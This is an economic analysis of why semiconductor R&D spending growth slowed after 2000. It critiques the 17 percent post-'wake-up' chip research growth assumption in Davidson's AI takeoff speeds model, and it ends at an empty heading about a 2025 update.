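IC Insights' average growth rates for research spending are nearly the same for 2008 to 2013 and 2013 to 2018. Moving both periods one year later shows growth falling by more than half, from about 6 percent for 2009 to 2014 to 2.7 percent for 2014 to 2019. The shift moves the start of the first period from the peak before the financial crisis to the bottom of the downturn.

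The same problem is more extreme for chip sales. SIA's annual factbook gives a twenty-year growth rate for world sales that varies widely between editions.

| Edition | Period | Sales at start | Sales at end | Nominal growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA (2019) | 1998–2018 | $125.6 billion | $468.8 billion | 6.8% |
| SIA's *2021 Factbook* (2021) | 2000–2020 | $204.4 billion | $440.4 billion | 3.9% |
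| SIA (2022) | 2001–2021 | $139.0 billion | $555.9 billion | 7.2% |

Most of the jump between the last two rows comes from dropping the year 2000. Starting in 2001 and still ending in 2020 gives 6.3 percent. Comparisons of research growth with sales growth have to use the same years for both, or research can appear to be growing much faster than sales when it isn't.

Growth in research spending is less sensitive to the choice of start year because spending fell less in 2001, but the start year still matters. IC Insights' data give nominal growth of roughly 4 to 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2020, and starting in 2002 instead adds more than a percentage point. Davidson's period starts at the dot-com peak, so his 4 percent figure, if anything, understates the growth in his own series.

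### What the American figures add

SIA's research figures cover companies based in the United States, wherever they do the work. These companies' research spending grew by 7.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2020, or about 5 percent after inflation. The previous edition, SIA (2020), gives 6.6 percent for 1999 to 2019. The companies accounted for 37 to 50 percent of IC Insights' total for world research spending in 2000 and about 64 percent in 2020. Their spending therefore grew faster than the rest of the industry's, and SIA's figures overstate growth for the industry as a whole.

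Official statistics count research done inside the United States, including by foreign companies. *U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries* (Moris and Rhodes, 2024) reports much faster growth from 2017 to 2020, when research spending by manufacturers of chips and other electronic components rose from $30.4 billion to $43.2 billion.

More than half of that rise came in 2020, when the official figure went up by 22.8 percent. SIA's total for American companies rose by 11 percent that year and IC Insights' world total by 5 percent. The official statisticians switched to a newer industry classification in 2020, and because they assign each company to one industry, reclassifying a company can move billions of dollars between categories. For 2018 they published only a range, $30.2 billion to $43.4 billion, because an exact number might have revealed individual companies' operations.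 Three years of this series are therefore weak evidence about the trend.

| Source and coverage | Measure | Period | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, chip and equipment makers worldwide, headline version | Effective researchers | 1971–2014 | – | 18 times the start | 6.8% |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, same companies, narrow version | Real | Early years, undated | – | – | about 10% |
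| *Takeoff speeds report*, same companies, narrow version | Real | 2000–2020 | – | – | about 4% |
| Hutcheson, chip and equipment makers worldwide, including engineering | Nominal | Years before 2005 | – | – | about 12% |
| SIA, companies based in the US | Nominal | 2000–2020 | about $11 billion | $44.0 billion | 7.2% |
| Moris and Rhodes, chip and component makers, work done in the US | Nominal | 2017–2020 | $30.4 billion | $43.2 billion | 12.4% |
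| Moris and Rhodes, equipment makers, work done in the US | Nominal | 2017–2020 | $3.7 billion | $4.8 billion | 8.8% |

The table gives no dollar levels for Davidson's series because his $70 billion base counts different companies.

### How past forecasts turned out

In 2005 Hutcheson projected that chip companies and their equipment suppliers would increase spending on research, development and engineering by 12.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2020, while chip sales grew by 6.5 percent a year. Under this projection, spending would rise more than sixfold and reach 40 percent of sales.

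Research spending was still far below 40 percent of sales in 2020. IC Insights' total for chip companies grew by about 4 percent a year from 2005 to 2020, or 1.8-fold overall. Adding about $8 billion for equipment makers, based on Varas and colleagues' breakdown for 2019, brings the 2020 total to around $77 billion, or 17 percent of sales. Hutcheson's growth rates imply that the share was also about 17 percent in 2004. He counted engineering work that IC Insights may leave out, but 40 percent of sales would have been $176 billion, and differences in coverage could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

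Hutcheson extended the existing trend to show that it couldn't last, and the slide adds, "Clearly, this is unaffordable." He argued that either research would have to become more efficient or Moore's law would have to slow down. He was right that growth of 12 percent would end, though nothing in the presentation suggests he expected the growth rate to fall by two thirds.

IC Insights repeatedly forecast that growth would recover. In January 2016 it predicted that spending would rise from $56.4 billion in 2015 to $76.3 billion in 2020, or 6.2 percent a year. (The bulletin's figure of 6.7 percent is the rate from 2016 onwards.) The first estimate of 2020 spending was $68.4 billion, about 10 percent below the forecast, and growth from 2015 had averaged 3.9 percent a year.

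The 2019 forecast did better over its first three years. Electronic Design reports that IC Insights expected spending to grow 5.5 percent a year from 2018 to 2023, because of three-dimensional chip stacking and other technical challenges. Spending fell by 1 percent in 2019 and rose by 5 percent in 2020, which left growth well below the forecast. A 13 percent rise in 2021 then brought the three-year average to almost exactly 5.5 percent, although high inflation that year made the real increase smaller.

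In January 2020 IC Insights again expected slightly faster growth, this time for 2019 to 2024, and cited the move to extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing finer patterns on chips. Growth sped up much more than it had expected in the first two years. A year after making that forecast, the firm still expected only 4 percent growth for 2021.

The firm could forecast accurately a few months ahead. In September 2012 it expected R&D spending of $53.4 billion for that year, according to Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Hit Record-High $53.4 Billion in 2012* (2012), and the total was $53.0 billion. Over several years, some ordinary industry forecasts were off by two percentage points a year or more, even though no change as drastic as wake-up occurred.

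## Why the growth slowed

Slower growth in chip sales accounts for most of the slowdown in research spending. Chip companies tend to spend about a seventh of their revenue on research, so research budgets could not keep growing quickly once sales growth slowed. Mergers, contract manufacturing and shared research had smaller effects. It is less clear whether lower returns on research also led companies to limit their spending.

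### Splitting the growth into sales and intensity

Research spending equals sales multiplied by research intensity, the share of sales that companies spend on research. With continuous rates, this gives a simple sum:

*growth of research spending = growth of sales + growth of research intensity*

If research spending rises from 10 to 20 percent of sales over 30 years, the rising share adds 2.3 percentage points to annual research growth (ln 2 ÷ 30, or 0.693 ÷ 30). Once the share stops rising, research spending grows only as fast as sales.

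The table splits growth in four periods, using continuous rates rounded to the nearest half point, with inflation left in.

| Period | Research intensity | Growth from sales | Growth from intensity | Growth of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1988 | 7–8% to about 11% | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| 1990–2000 | about 11% to about 13% | 14.5 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 2000–2008 | about 13% to 17.5% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
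| 2008–2020 | 17.5% to 14.5% | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

Research growth fell by 10 points between the 1990s and 2000–2008. Sales growth fell by 12 points, but a faster rise in research intensity offset two of those points. After 2008, sales growth recovered somewhat, but intensity went from adding 3.5 points a year to research growth to subtracting 1.5, and research growth fell again. The drop in 2001 therefore seems to have come from slower sales growth, and the drop in 2009 from falling intensity.

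Inflation doesn't affect the first comparison, because American consumer prices rose by just under 3 percent a year in both periods, but it does affect comparisons with 1978–1988, when prices rose by about 6 percent a year.

The early figures are rough. Sales in the first row come from a table published by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, which lists world chip production of $10.2 billion in 1978 and $56.7 billion in 1988. The 1988 figure is higher than the roughly $50 billion market of 1990, so the table probably includes chips that companies made for their own use. The table also ends in a boom year. If the 1978 figure is comparable with the 1990 market, sales grew by only about 13 percent a year between 1978 and 1990, and research spending in 1978 was $0.7 to $0.8 billion, about twice the estimate based on IC Insights' growth rates.

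SIA puts semiconductor sales in 2000 at $204 billion, while a speaker at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) put them at $228 billion. The split above uses the midpoint and assumes that research spending was 13 percent of sales.

The choice of 2000 as the dividing line matters more than either uncertainty. Slower sales growth explains about nine-tenths of the slowdown in research spending between the 1990s and 2000–2020, but only about 40 percent if the line moves to 2001. Sales fell by a third in 2001 and research spending by only a tenth, so research spending jumped as a share of sales, and moving the line puts that jump in the earlier period.

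It is fairer to compare growth before and after a year that is away from both the boom and the crash. KPMG's *The right to win in semiconductors* (2016) reports that chip sales grew by an average of 12 percent a year in the 15 years before 2007 and 3 percent a year afterwards. Over nearly the same periods, IC Insights' figures imply that growth in research spending fell from about 14 percent a year to 4 percent. Slower sales growth again accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall.

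### Why sales growth fell

Rhines (2019), in *Predicting Semiconductor Business Trends After Moore's Law*, estimates that revenue per transistor falls by about 32 percent a year. At that rate, chip companies have to sell 47 percent more transistors each year to keep their revenue steady.

Falling prices alone can't explain the slowdown, because prices fell at least as fast when sales were booming. At the National Research Council's 2001 symposium, the economist Dale Jorgenson reported that memory prices had been falling by about 40 percent a year and microprocessor prices by about 50 percent. Both had fallen faster after 1995. In the 1990s, buyers responded to lower prices by buying so many more chips that total sales still rose. After 2000, volume grew only slightly faster than prices fell.

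Much of the earlier growth had come from new uses for chips. According to the chip executive Mark Pinto, also speaking at the National Research Council symposium, communications chips made up 17 percent of a $151 billion market in 1995. By 2000 their share had risen to 26 percent of a $228 billion market, so they accounted for about 44 percent of the growth in chip sales over those five years. Pinto expected network operators to cut their capital spending by 10 to 30 percent a year through 2002, and listed a lack of applications among the possible barriers to further progress.

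Others in the industry expected fast growth to continue. One speaker, quoted in the National Research Council volume, put long-run sales growth at about 15 percent a year and expected sales to grow from around $200 billion to "an appreciable fraction of a trillion dollars" within ten years. Sales were still only $354 billion in 2015.

Rhines, who ran the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, offers a model of how markets mature. It uses the Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve in which the total number of units sold by time *t* is

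*y* = *a* × exp(*b* × exp(−*ct*))

with *b* negative. The percentage growth rate is then −*bc* × exp(−*ct*), which shrinks by the same proportion every year. Growth is fastest in percentage terms at the very start, when the total is tiny. Rhines fitted the curve to shipments of notebook computers up to 2001, and it predicted shipments up to 2016 almost exactly.

The model works well for a single product, but an industry can keep growing if new products arrive as old ones saturate. Rhines doesn't think the chip industry as a whole has matured. A similar curve for transistors shows annual shipments speeding up until about 2038, and chip sales rose by 22 percent in 2017 after two flat years. So the slow growth after 2000 might reflect a gap between big new uses, which would make a return to faster growth more likely than if the market were saturated.

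### Why intensity could not make up the difference

IC Insights puts average research intensity from 1978 to 2018 at 14.5 percent. That figure is probably total research spending divided by total sales, which gives recent years most of the weight. A simple average of the yearly figures would be closer to 13 percent, because intensity was only 7 to 8 percent in the late 1970s and 10 to 12 percent in the early 1990s.

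R&D intensity then rose well above the long-run average. Design & Reuse gives a mean of 16.0 percent for 2000 to 2015, with little sign of decline by 2015. Intensity later fell to 13.5 percent in 2017 and 13.0 percent in 2018, when memory-chip sales soared, then rose to 14.6 percent in 2019, when those sales fell by a third (Semiconductor Digest, 2020). It was 14.5 percent in 2020 and slipped again in 2021 as sales boomed.

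These ratios also depend on whose sales figures are used. WSTS (2021), the industry's trade statistics body, put 2020 sales at $440 billion. IC Insights' ratio of 14.5 percent implies sales closer to $490 billion. Using the WSTS figure would raise the ratio to about 16 percent.

Rhines disputes the earlier rise and says research intensity stayed at roughly 14 percent for more than thirty years. If so, intensity added almost nothing to research growth after the mid-1980s, and slower sales growth explains nearly all of the slowdown. IC Insights' figures for the early 1990s are hard to reconcile with Rhines's account, but in both sources intensity changed much less than sales did.

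Intensity can't rise indefinitely because sales also have to pay for making chips, replacing equipment and rewarding investors. Intensity doubles roughly every 12 years at the growth rates behind Hutcheson's 2005 warning, about 6 percent a year for sales and 12 percent for research spending. If research spending grew by Davidson's 17 percent a year in a future surge while sales grew by 5 percent, intensity would go from 14.5 to 40 percent in about eight and a half years.

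Individual companies can raise the share of sales they spend on research further than the industry as a whole can. Intel spent 9.3 percent of its sales on research in 1995 and 24.0 percent in 2015, which added almost five percentage points a year to the growth of its research budget. In 2016 the share fell to 22.4 percent, according to IC Insights, and Intel's research spending grew more slowly than its average over the previous five years.

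### Mergers and contract manufacturers

IC Insights has blamed mergers for much of the weak growth in the 2010s. Merged companies often cut overlapping jobs and research projects, and IC Insights counted more than 90 deals worth over $250 billion between 2015 and the start of 2019. Research spending rose by only about 1 percent in both 2015 and 2016, during the largest wave of deals. Qualcomm's research spending fell by 7 percent in 2016, compared with a 2015 total that included CSR, a British chip designer it had bought.

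But growth in research spending had been slowing for decades before the mergers, and it recovered to 6 percent in 2017 and 7 percent in 2018. According to KPMG, the causation also ran partly the other way, because slow sales and rising research costs pushed companies to merge. Rhines found no visible drop in the industry's research after the mergers. Samsung and TSMC gained market share between 2010 and 2016 without relying on acquisitions, and the combined share of the fifty largest companies had been falling for years before the mergers.

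The estimated effect of mergers is small, even on generous assumptions. Suppose research spending would otherwise have grown by 4 percent in both 2015 and 2016, its average rate over the previous decade, and that mergers caused the entire shortfall. They would then have lowered spending by about 6 percent and annual growth between 2008 and 2018 by 0.6 percentage points.

Contract manufacturing also saves research by reducing duplicated work. When many chip companies ran their own factories, each had to develop its own manufacturing process. TSMC can develop one process and spread the cost over hundreds of customers. As companies gave up their factories, TSMC took on more of this work, and its research intensity rose from 3.1 percent in 2000 to about 8 percent in 2012, according to IC Insights (2012). Semiconductor Digest cites a Gartner analyst's forecast that only about ten companies would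 be making the most advanced chips by 2014.

None of these sources estimates how much research spending the change saved, but the amount spent on process research sets a rough limit. Varas and colleagues attribute 13 percent of the industry's 2019 research spending to wafer fabrication. If the industry would otherwise have spent three times as much on fabrication research, its total research spending would have been 26 percent higher. Spread over 20 years, that would have added about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth.

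The true effect was probably smaller. Contract manufacturers also let new companies enter the business without building a factory, and each of those companies pays for its own design research. Industry-wide research intensity was highest between 2000 and 2015, while many companies were outsourcing their manufacturing, which is evidence against a large net saving.

### Equipment makers and shared research

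Equipment makers had trouble paying for research long before growth slowed. In *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, Webre (1987) estimated that equipment makers spent about $500 million a year on research, while American chipmakers spent only $200 to $300 million on improving manufacturing. Many equipment makers were small and specialised, and Webre doubted that they could afford much research. Competitors could also copy manufacturing improvements fairly easily, so companies gained less from making them.

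By 2005 Hutcheson was reporting that a flat equipment market had forced suppliers to cap their research because the return was too low. Suppliers had spent about $12 billion preparing for larger, 300-millimetre wafers between 1996 and 2003, according to a white paper described by Silicon Semiconductor. Several had also put hundreds of millions of dollars into a lithography method using 157-nanometre light, which the industry dropped in favour of a cheaper extension of existing machines.

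This may help explain the slowdown in Davidson's series, but it doesn't directly explain the one in IC Insights' series, which excludes equipment makers. Hutcheson argued that the suppliers' cuts shifted the burden back to chipmakers, which would have raised IC Insights' figures.

Research spending also grew slowly at the companies that make important parts for chipmaking machines. SEMI's *Critical Subsystems Suppliers' R&D Spend Holding Up* (2019) puts their long-run growth at about 2 percent a year, rising to closer to 4 percent in the years before 2019. However, these companies spent less than $800 million on research in total. ASML's rapid growth in the late 2010s also suggests that any cap on suppliers' research was temporary, at least for the strongest firms.

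Research consortia could have reduced spending by eliminating duplicate work. SEMATECH began in 1987 and 1988 with 14 American chipmakers and a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. If all 14 had each planned to spend a dollar on the same project, doing it once would have saved $13. But sharing can also increase research, because follow-on projects that were too expensive may become worthwhile when companies split the cost of the early steps.

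In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) estimated the net effect by comparing the research intensity of members and non-members, allowing for each company's usual level and for industry-wide changes in each year. In data for 1971 to 1993, membership appeared to lower research by about 2 percent of sales in the long run. The estimates grew when they added more companies and extended the data to 1998, but so did the margins of error. When they analysed year-to-year changes instead of levels, they mostly could not distinguish the effect from zero. They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research "somewhat".

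Cutting research spending by 2 percent of sales would take a firm from 12 to 10 percent, reducing its research by a sixth. But SEMATECH's members did perhaps a third of the world's chip research, so the industry total would have fallen by about 6 percent. If the cut took a decade, it would have lowered annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points. Some of Flamm and Wang's larger estimates would double that.

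Timing is a further reason to doubt that consortia caused the main slowdown. Research growth fell most sharply after 2000, more than a decade after SEMATECH started. From 1992 the consortium tried to shorten the time between generations of chip technology, which could have forced companies outside it to spend more to catch up. Flamm and Wang note that research spending jumped as a share of sales across the industry in 1998.

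In *The R&D Crisis redux*, Hutcheson (2025) nonetheless credits "collaboration and consolidation" with solving the problem he had described twenty years earlier. That could be true of the most advanced manufacturing research, where both were strongest. Slower sales growth better explains the industry-wide figures.

### Recessions

Industry slumps directly slowed the growth of research spending. If companies had kept their research budgets level in the four years when they cut them, and everything else had stayed the same, spending in 2020 would have been 26 percent higher, and annual growth since 2000 about 1.2 percentage points faster. That probably overstates the lasting effect, because companies increased research quickly after the worst slumps and would have had less lost spending to restore without the cuts.

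Recessions also don't explain why growth stayed slower after they ended. Chip production fell by 12 percent in 1985, but research growth stayed fast for another fifteen years because sales soon boomed again. After 2001, sales recovered but didn't return to their old growth rate. Companies may also have become more cautious. In 2020 they limited research increases during the pandemic even though sales rose by 11 percent, according to Semiconductor Digest.

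The estimates for mergers, contract manufacturing, consortia and recessions can't simply be added, because some of the same cuts would appear in more than one. Each is about one percentage point a year or less, while annual growth in research spending was more than 11 points lower in 2000–2020 than in the 1990s.

### Did companies spend less because research paid less?

Chip research has become harder, which could either raise or lower spending. Companies may have to spend more on each new generation of chips to keep up with their rivals, or they may decide that the next generation is no longer worth the cost.

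A simple economic model that Flamm and Wang adapted helps to separate the two responses. Companies in the model do research to reduce their production costs, and new competitors enter until there are no excess profits left. If 1 percent more research lowers the cost of each unit by α percent, the industry spends this share of its sales on research:

*research intensity* = α / (1 + α)

In the model, a research intensity of 14.5 percent corresponds to an α of about 0.17, meaning that a 1 percent increase in research lowers costs by about 0.17 percent. If every cost reduction required twice as much research as before but α stayed the same, intensity would not change. Intensity falls only if α falls, so that the same percentage increase in research lowers costs by a smaller percentage. Flamm and Wang warn that the model fits real industries poorly, so it is better for checking the logic than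 for estimating returns.

By this standard, worse returns don't explain the first and largest slowdown. Research growth fell from 16 to 6 percent a year after 2000, while intensity rose to a record. Companies were spending a larger share of their income on research, plausibly because each generation cost more. IC Insights gives the same reason for the long rise in Intel's intensity.

Hutcheson estimates that the cost of the research needed to bring a new manufacturing process to its first product has been growing by close to 30 percent per generation. On that trend, 7A, a process now in early research, would cost just under $10 billion. Hutcheson thinks mergers offer little further relief, because so few companies still develop such processes.

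The period after 2008 fits the worse-returns explanation better. Research kept getting harder, yet intensity fell from 17.5 to 14.5 percent. Companies that stopped developing advanced processes presumably decided the return was too low, as equipment makers had in the early 2000s. But the fall is measured from a recession year with unusually weak sales, and most of it came when memory sales surged in 2017 and 2018. Higher memory prices raise sales, which lowers intensity even if companies' views of research stay the same.

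Rhines takes the industry's steady research intensity as a sign of confidence, and asks why managers would invest nearly 14 percent of revenue in research if they expected sales to keep growing by less than 3 percent a year. They may have had little choice, because a chip company that cuts its research can lose its customers to a rival within a generation or two. The whole industry may therefore keep spending even when the collective return is poor.

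Poor returns to research could also reduce sales. If chips improve more slowly, customers have less reason to replace old ones, so sales grow more slowly, and then research budgets do too. Hutcheson described this as a "downward spiral" in 2005. The split into sales and intensity would then count the whole effect under sales, where it would look like weak demand.

Disappointing technical progress is unlikely to have caused the slowdown that began in 2001, because sales growth collapsed while the technology was still improving unusually quickly. Chipmakers had sped up from a new generation every three years to one every two years in the mid-1990s, and at the 2001 symposium Jorgenson expected the faster pace to last until at least 2003. For the 2010s, the data aren't enough to separate weak demand from disappointing progress, since companies don't publish what individual research projects earned.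 The estimated returns to research measure how much computing improved, not how much money companies made from the improvement.

The evidence suggests that sales were the main limit on research budgets after 2000, and that the rising difficulty of research increased the share of sales spent on it until about 2008. The effect of rising difficulty after that is unclear. A large new source of demand could therefore raise research growth again even if that share stayed the same. The demand would have to be very large, because research spending can't keep growing at 17 percent a year unless sales eventually grow that fast too or someone other than the industry's customers pays.

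## Whether a stronger incentive would outweigh the larger base

If AI made computation far more valuable, it would be worth spending far more on chip research, no matter how much the industry already spent. The larger base mainly affects how quickly spending could reach that higher level. Each percentage point of growth now takes many more engineers than it did in the 1980s, although the industry is also closer to that level. Davidson's central guess of 17 percent growth a year is a judgement about how these factors balance. The Full Takeoff Model uses that number as an input, so running the model can't show whether it is right.

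### How wake-up works in the model

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production equations, for ordinary goods and services, chip research, and AI software research. Each turns labour, capital and computing power into output, and AI gradually takes over more of the tasks. The supply of human labour is set outside the model, so the hiring of chip engineers does not respond to how profitable it would be. Davidson chose one growth rate for the years before wake-up and a higher one for the years after.

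The switch happens when AI could "readily" automate a certain share of the economy's tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. Open Philanthropy's long summary puts the threshold at 6 percent of tasks in the main text and 3 percent in a footnote. A 2025 update of the model also uses 6 percent, so the 3 percent figure is probably left over from an earlier version.

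Workers earn about half of the world's output of roughly $100 trillion, so 6 percent of tasks is about $3 trillion of work a year. AI could do that much work if everyone adopted it wherever it was profitable, but AI companies' actual revenue could be much lower at that point. When Davidson wrote, he thought AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of tasks.

The threshold stands in for the moment when powerful people change their minds, which is harder to model and could come well before AI reaches 6 percent or some time after.

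At wake-up, the growth of human labour and capital in chip research rises from about 4 percent a year to 17 percent. Labour growth in AI software research rises much less, from about 20 percent to 25 percent, because it was already fast. World spending on computation starts to double about every three years, and AI developers devote a rapidly rising share of the world's chips to the largest training run. AI's own contribution to research multiplies the effect of human investment. If human investment doubles the research effort and automation doubles it again, total effort quadruples.

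Davidson concedes that he left out the profit motive. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he describes his assumptions about investment before and after wake-up as "hacky". The money might come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors who have seen a good demonstration, but he models neither source in detail. So in his model, chip research speeds up by the same amount whether AI companies are making large profits or struggling to charge for their products. Davidson has acknowledged that AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they couldn't raise the money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after wake-up.

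A reviewer complained more generally in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the model contains many specific assumptions about how one quantity depends on another, and that these "could just be completely off". The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking how well it predicts the next ten years. That would be a useful test of the rest of the model, but not of wake-up, which by Davidson's definition hadn't happened by 2022.

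The reviewer also wanted the model to include delays in putting AI to use. If companies take years to adopt a new system, AI could pass the 6 percent threshold long before anyone earns enough from it to fund more chip research.

### What better chips would be worth to a buyer

In Davidson's example, a developer about to spend $1 trillion on computation would pay up to $500 billion for research that doubled computation per dollar. To judge whether the research would be a good buy, we need to compare that amount with the cost of a doubling rather than with a single year's research spending. We can estimate that cost from other numbers in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson's central estimate is that computation per dollar doubles about five times each time cumulative spending doubles, so one doubling of computation per dollar takes a 14 percent increase in cumulative spending. Cumulative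 spending was about 17 times the annual figure, or roughly $1.2 trillion. On these numbers, the increase would cost about $170 billion and save the developer $500 billion.

But the industry would have spent that $170 billion within two and a half years anyway. A patient developer could wait and get the better chips without paying for the research. The $500 billion is therefore too high an estimate of what the developer would pay, unless waiting would do it great harm. That could be true of a company that expects a rival to beat it, or a government that sees AI as a military technology.

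Spending $170 billion on research in one year would probably achieve less than spending it over two and a half years, because more teams would duplicate each other's work. New designs also take time to reach the factory.

### Why the base doesn't set the target

A simple calculation shows how much research would be worth doing. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose AI developers plan to spend an amount *C* on computation, and the world spends *R* on chip research. Raising research by 1 percent costs 0.01 × *R*. Suppose this lowers the cost of computation by α percent. Developers can then buy what they had planned for α percent less, which saves them 0.01 × α × *C*. More research is worth paying for as long as the saving is larger than the cost, so the best level of research is the one at which they are equal:

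*best level of research = α × C*

If spending on computation rises tenfold and α stays the same, the best level of research also rises tenfold. The amount the industry spends today doesn't appear in the formula. It only determines how far spending has to rise, and so how long the rise takes at a given continuous growth rate:

*years needed = ln(target ÷ base) ÷ growth rate*

The table applies this to a target of $800 billion a year, starting from an industry that spends $80 billion and from one that spends $4 billion.

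| Base | Rise needed | Years at 17% | Years at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | 10-fold | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| $4 billion | 200-fold | 31.2 | 15.1 |

The small industry would take longer to reach the target even if it grew twice as fast, so in this sense a large base is an advantage. It is a smaller advantage in Davidson's model, because computation per dollar there depends on how many times cumulative spending doubles, and an industry already close to its target has fewer doublings left.

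The calculation leaves out a lot. Developers would probably buy more computation as it became cheaper, which would make research more valuable. But α might fall as research expanded, and then the best level of research would rise by a smaller percentage than spending on computation.

The most important omission is that whoever pays for research usually gets only part of the benefit. If the funder captures a share *s* of the saving, the funder's best level of research falls to:

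*funder's best level of research = s × α × C*

In Davidson's example, a chip company might be able to raise its prices enough to capture a tenth of the developer's saving. A doubling of computation per dollar would then be worth $50 billion to the company, far less than the $170 billion it would cost. The company would have to capture at least a third of the saving to break even. A developer that funds the research has a similar problem if its rivals can buy the improved chips.

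Chip companies probably capture only a small part of the benefit today. They spend about a seventh of their sales on research, which corresponds to an α of 0.17 in Flamm and Wang's model. Davidson's estimate of the returns implies a much larger effect. A permanent 1 percent increase in annual research spending would eventually raise cumulative spending by 1 percent and computation per dollar by about 5 percent. Companies that captured most of this gain would presumably spend far more than they do. Spending may also be low because the full gain takes decades to build up and because many chips do jobs for which extra computation is worth little.

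Wake-up could therefore raise research spending in two ways, the simpler of which is through higher chip sales. If companies kept spending about a seventh of sales on research, sales of $1 trillion a year would fund about $145 billion of research, less than twice Davidson's base for 2022. Sales of $10 trillion would fund about $1.4 trillion.

Research could also grow faster than sales if the people paying for it captured more of the benefit. A government might fund chip research to benefit every AI developer in the country, or a large developer might pay a chip company to develop designs that only that developer could buy. Competition could have a similar effect, since chip companies have to keep up with rivals even if buyers get most of the benefit.

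*GATE* (2025) is a newer economic model that calculates investment instead of assuming it. It comes from Epoch AI, the research group that also programmed the Full Takeoff Model. According to *Announcing GATE*, an imaginary planner divides investment and computing power to maximise the lifetime well-being of a typical household. Investment in research therefore depends on its expected return, unlike in Davidson's model.

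A planner of this kind counts everyone's benefits, as if *s* were 1. Real companies don't, so Epoch AI included an "R&D wedge" to allow for benefits that spill over to others. The documentation gives this equation for progress in software, and chip research works the same way:

*g* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × *I*^λ

Here *g* is the growth rate of efficiency before an adjustment for physical or theoretical limits, *S* is the current level of efficiency, and *I* is research spending. The constant θ sets the overall pace, and φ determines how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If λ is less than 1, doubling the research budget in a given year yields less than twice the progress, which gives the planner a reason to spread research over time.

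*GATE* also makes it expensive to expand computing capacity and other capital quickly. These adjustment costs apply to equipment and buildings, but the number of trained people may be the hardest thing to expand quickly in chip research.

### What growth costs from a large base

Growth of 17 percent from Davidson's 2022 base of about $80 billion would add about $15 billion in the first year. In the later 1980s, when the industry was spending $3 billion a year, the same growth rate required only about $0.6 billion more. The table shows the increases that different growth rates would require from the $80 billion base, adjusted for inflation.

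| Growth rate | Extra spending in first year | Annual spending after 5 years | Years to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $3 billion | $98 billion | 58 |
| 8% | $7 billion | $119 billion | 29 |
| 10% | $8 billion | $132 billion | 23 |
| 17% | $15 billion | $187 billion | 13.5 |
| 35% | $34 billion | $460 billion | 6.6 |

The yearly increases also grow. At 17 percent annual growth, the industry would be spending about $440 billion a year on research after ten years, and the tenth year's increase alone would be about $68 billion, roughly what the whole industry spent in 2020.

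The first year's increase of $15 billion would be less than 1 percent of the world's spending on research of all kinds, which Davidson puts at about $2 trillion a year. After ten years, chip research would have grown from 4 percent of today's world total to about 22 percent of it. A surge could therefore start by drawing people and equipment from other fields without disrupting them much, but it would be much harder to continue that way for a decade. In the 1980s, chip research was small enough to grow for many years before it made much difference to other employers of scientists and engineers.

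Davidson takes the size of the base into account elsewhere in his forecast. He expects research spending on AI software to grow by 25 percent a year after wake-up, compared with 17 percent for chip research, partly because software research was starting from only $10 billion to $20 billion a year. But he also notes that it was already growing by more than 17 percent a year, so the smaller base explains only part of the difference.

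He uses the same reasoning when he runs the model thousands of times with different assumptions. In runs where advanced AI takes less computing power to train, he tends to assume that investment grows faster because it starts from a lower level. He bases neither choice on a measured relationship between the size of a research field and how fast it can grow.

### Davidson's estimate and its limits

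Davidson based the 17 percent on the growth of government research after the Second World War, the past growth of research in chips and other fields, and the recent growth of a few chip companies. He chose a rate slightly above most of these precedents because he expects enormous demand once training runs costing trillions of dollars are in prospect. He also thinks enough able people could move into chip research from other fields. He would be surprised if growth were below 8 percent, which is not unusual for a research field, or above 35 percent, which would double the field in two years.

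The range is so wide that after five years, annual spending would be almost four times as high at 35 percent growth as at 8 percent. If Davidson's 3.5-year doubling time is right and the 17 percent figure is wrong, growth would be about 20 percent, and a tenfold rise would take about 11.5 years instead of 13.5. But Open Philanthropy's summary gives a doubling time of about four years, which fits 17 percent.

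Spending might also jump before it settles into steady growth. Davidson finds it plausible that annual spending would more than double soon after wake-up, although he isn't sure the industry could use that much money productively. A sudden doubling would put spending about four years ahead of the path of 17 percent annual growth.

The *Takeoff speeds report* caps semiconductor research spending at 3 percent of world output, about 35 times the $70 billion base. Davidson derived this ceiling by assuming that chip revenue was heading for $30 trillion a year and that research would remain about a sixth of revenue. This gave $5 trillion, which he halved because it was so far above the world's total research spending.

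Research spending of $70 billion is about an eighth of the $550 billion in revenue, not a sixth, so the estimate should have been $3.8 trillion before halving. The $30 trillion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, where Davidson limits spending on computation to 10 percent of world output, or about $10 trillion. An eighth of that is about $1.3 trillion. That figure is closer to the ceiling in Open Philanthropy's summary, which is 1 percent of world output instead of 3 percent. At 17 percent annual growth, spending would reach the lower ceiling in about 15 years, six years sooner than the higher one.

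The choice of ceiling probably makes little difference to Davidson's results. With his best-guess inputs, AI goes from being able to automate 20 percent of tasks to all of them in about five years. Wake-up comes somewhat earlier, when AI can automate 6 percent of tasks, but even ten years of growth at 17 percent a year would leave research spending well below either ceiling.

Davidson lists seven assumptions that have the largest effect on takeoff speed, and the growth rate of chip research isn't among them. The most important are how much computing power it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and how much less it takes to train AI that can do 20 percent of them. An error of several percentage points in the 17 percent growth rate would matter much less to his forecast than to a forecast of chip prices.

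### The 2025 update

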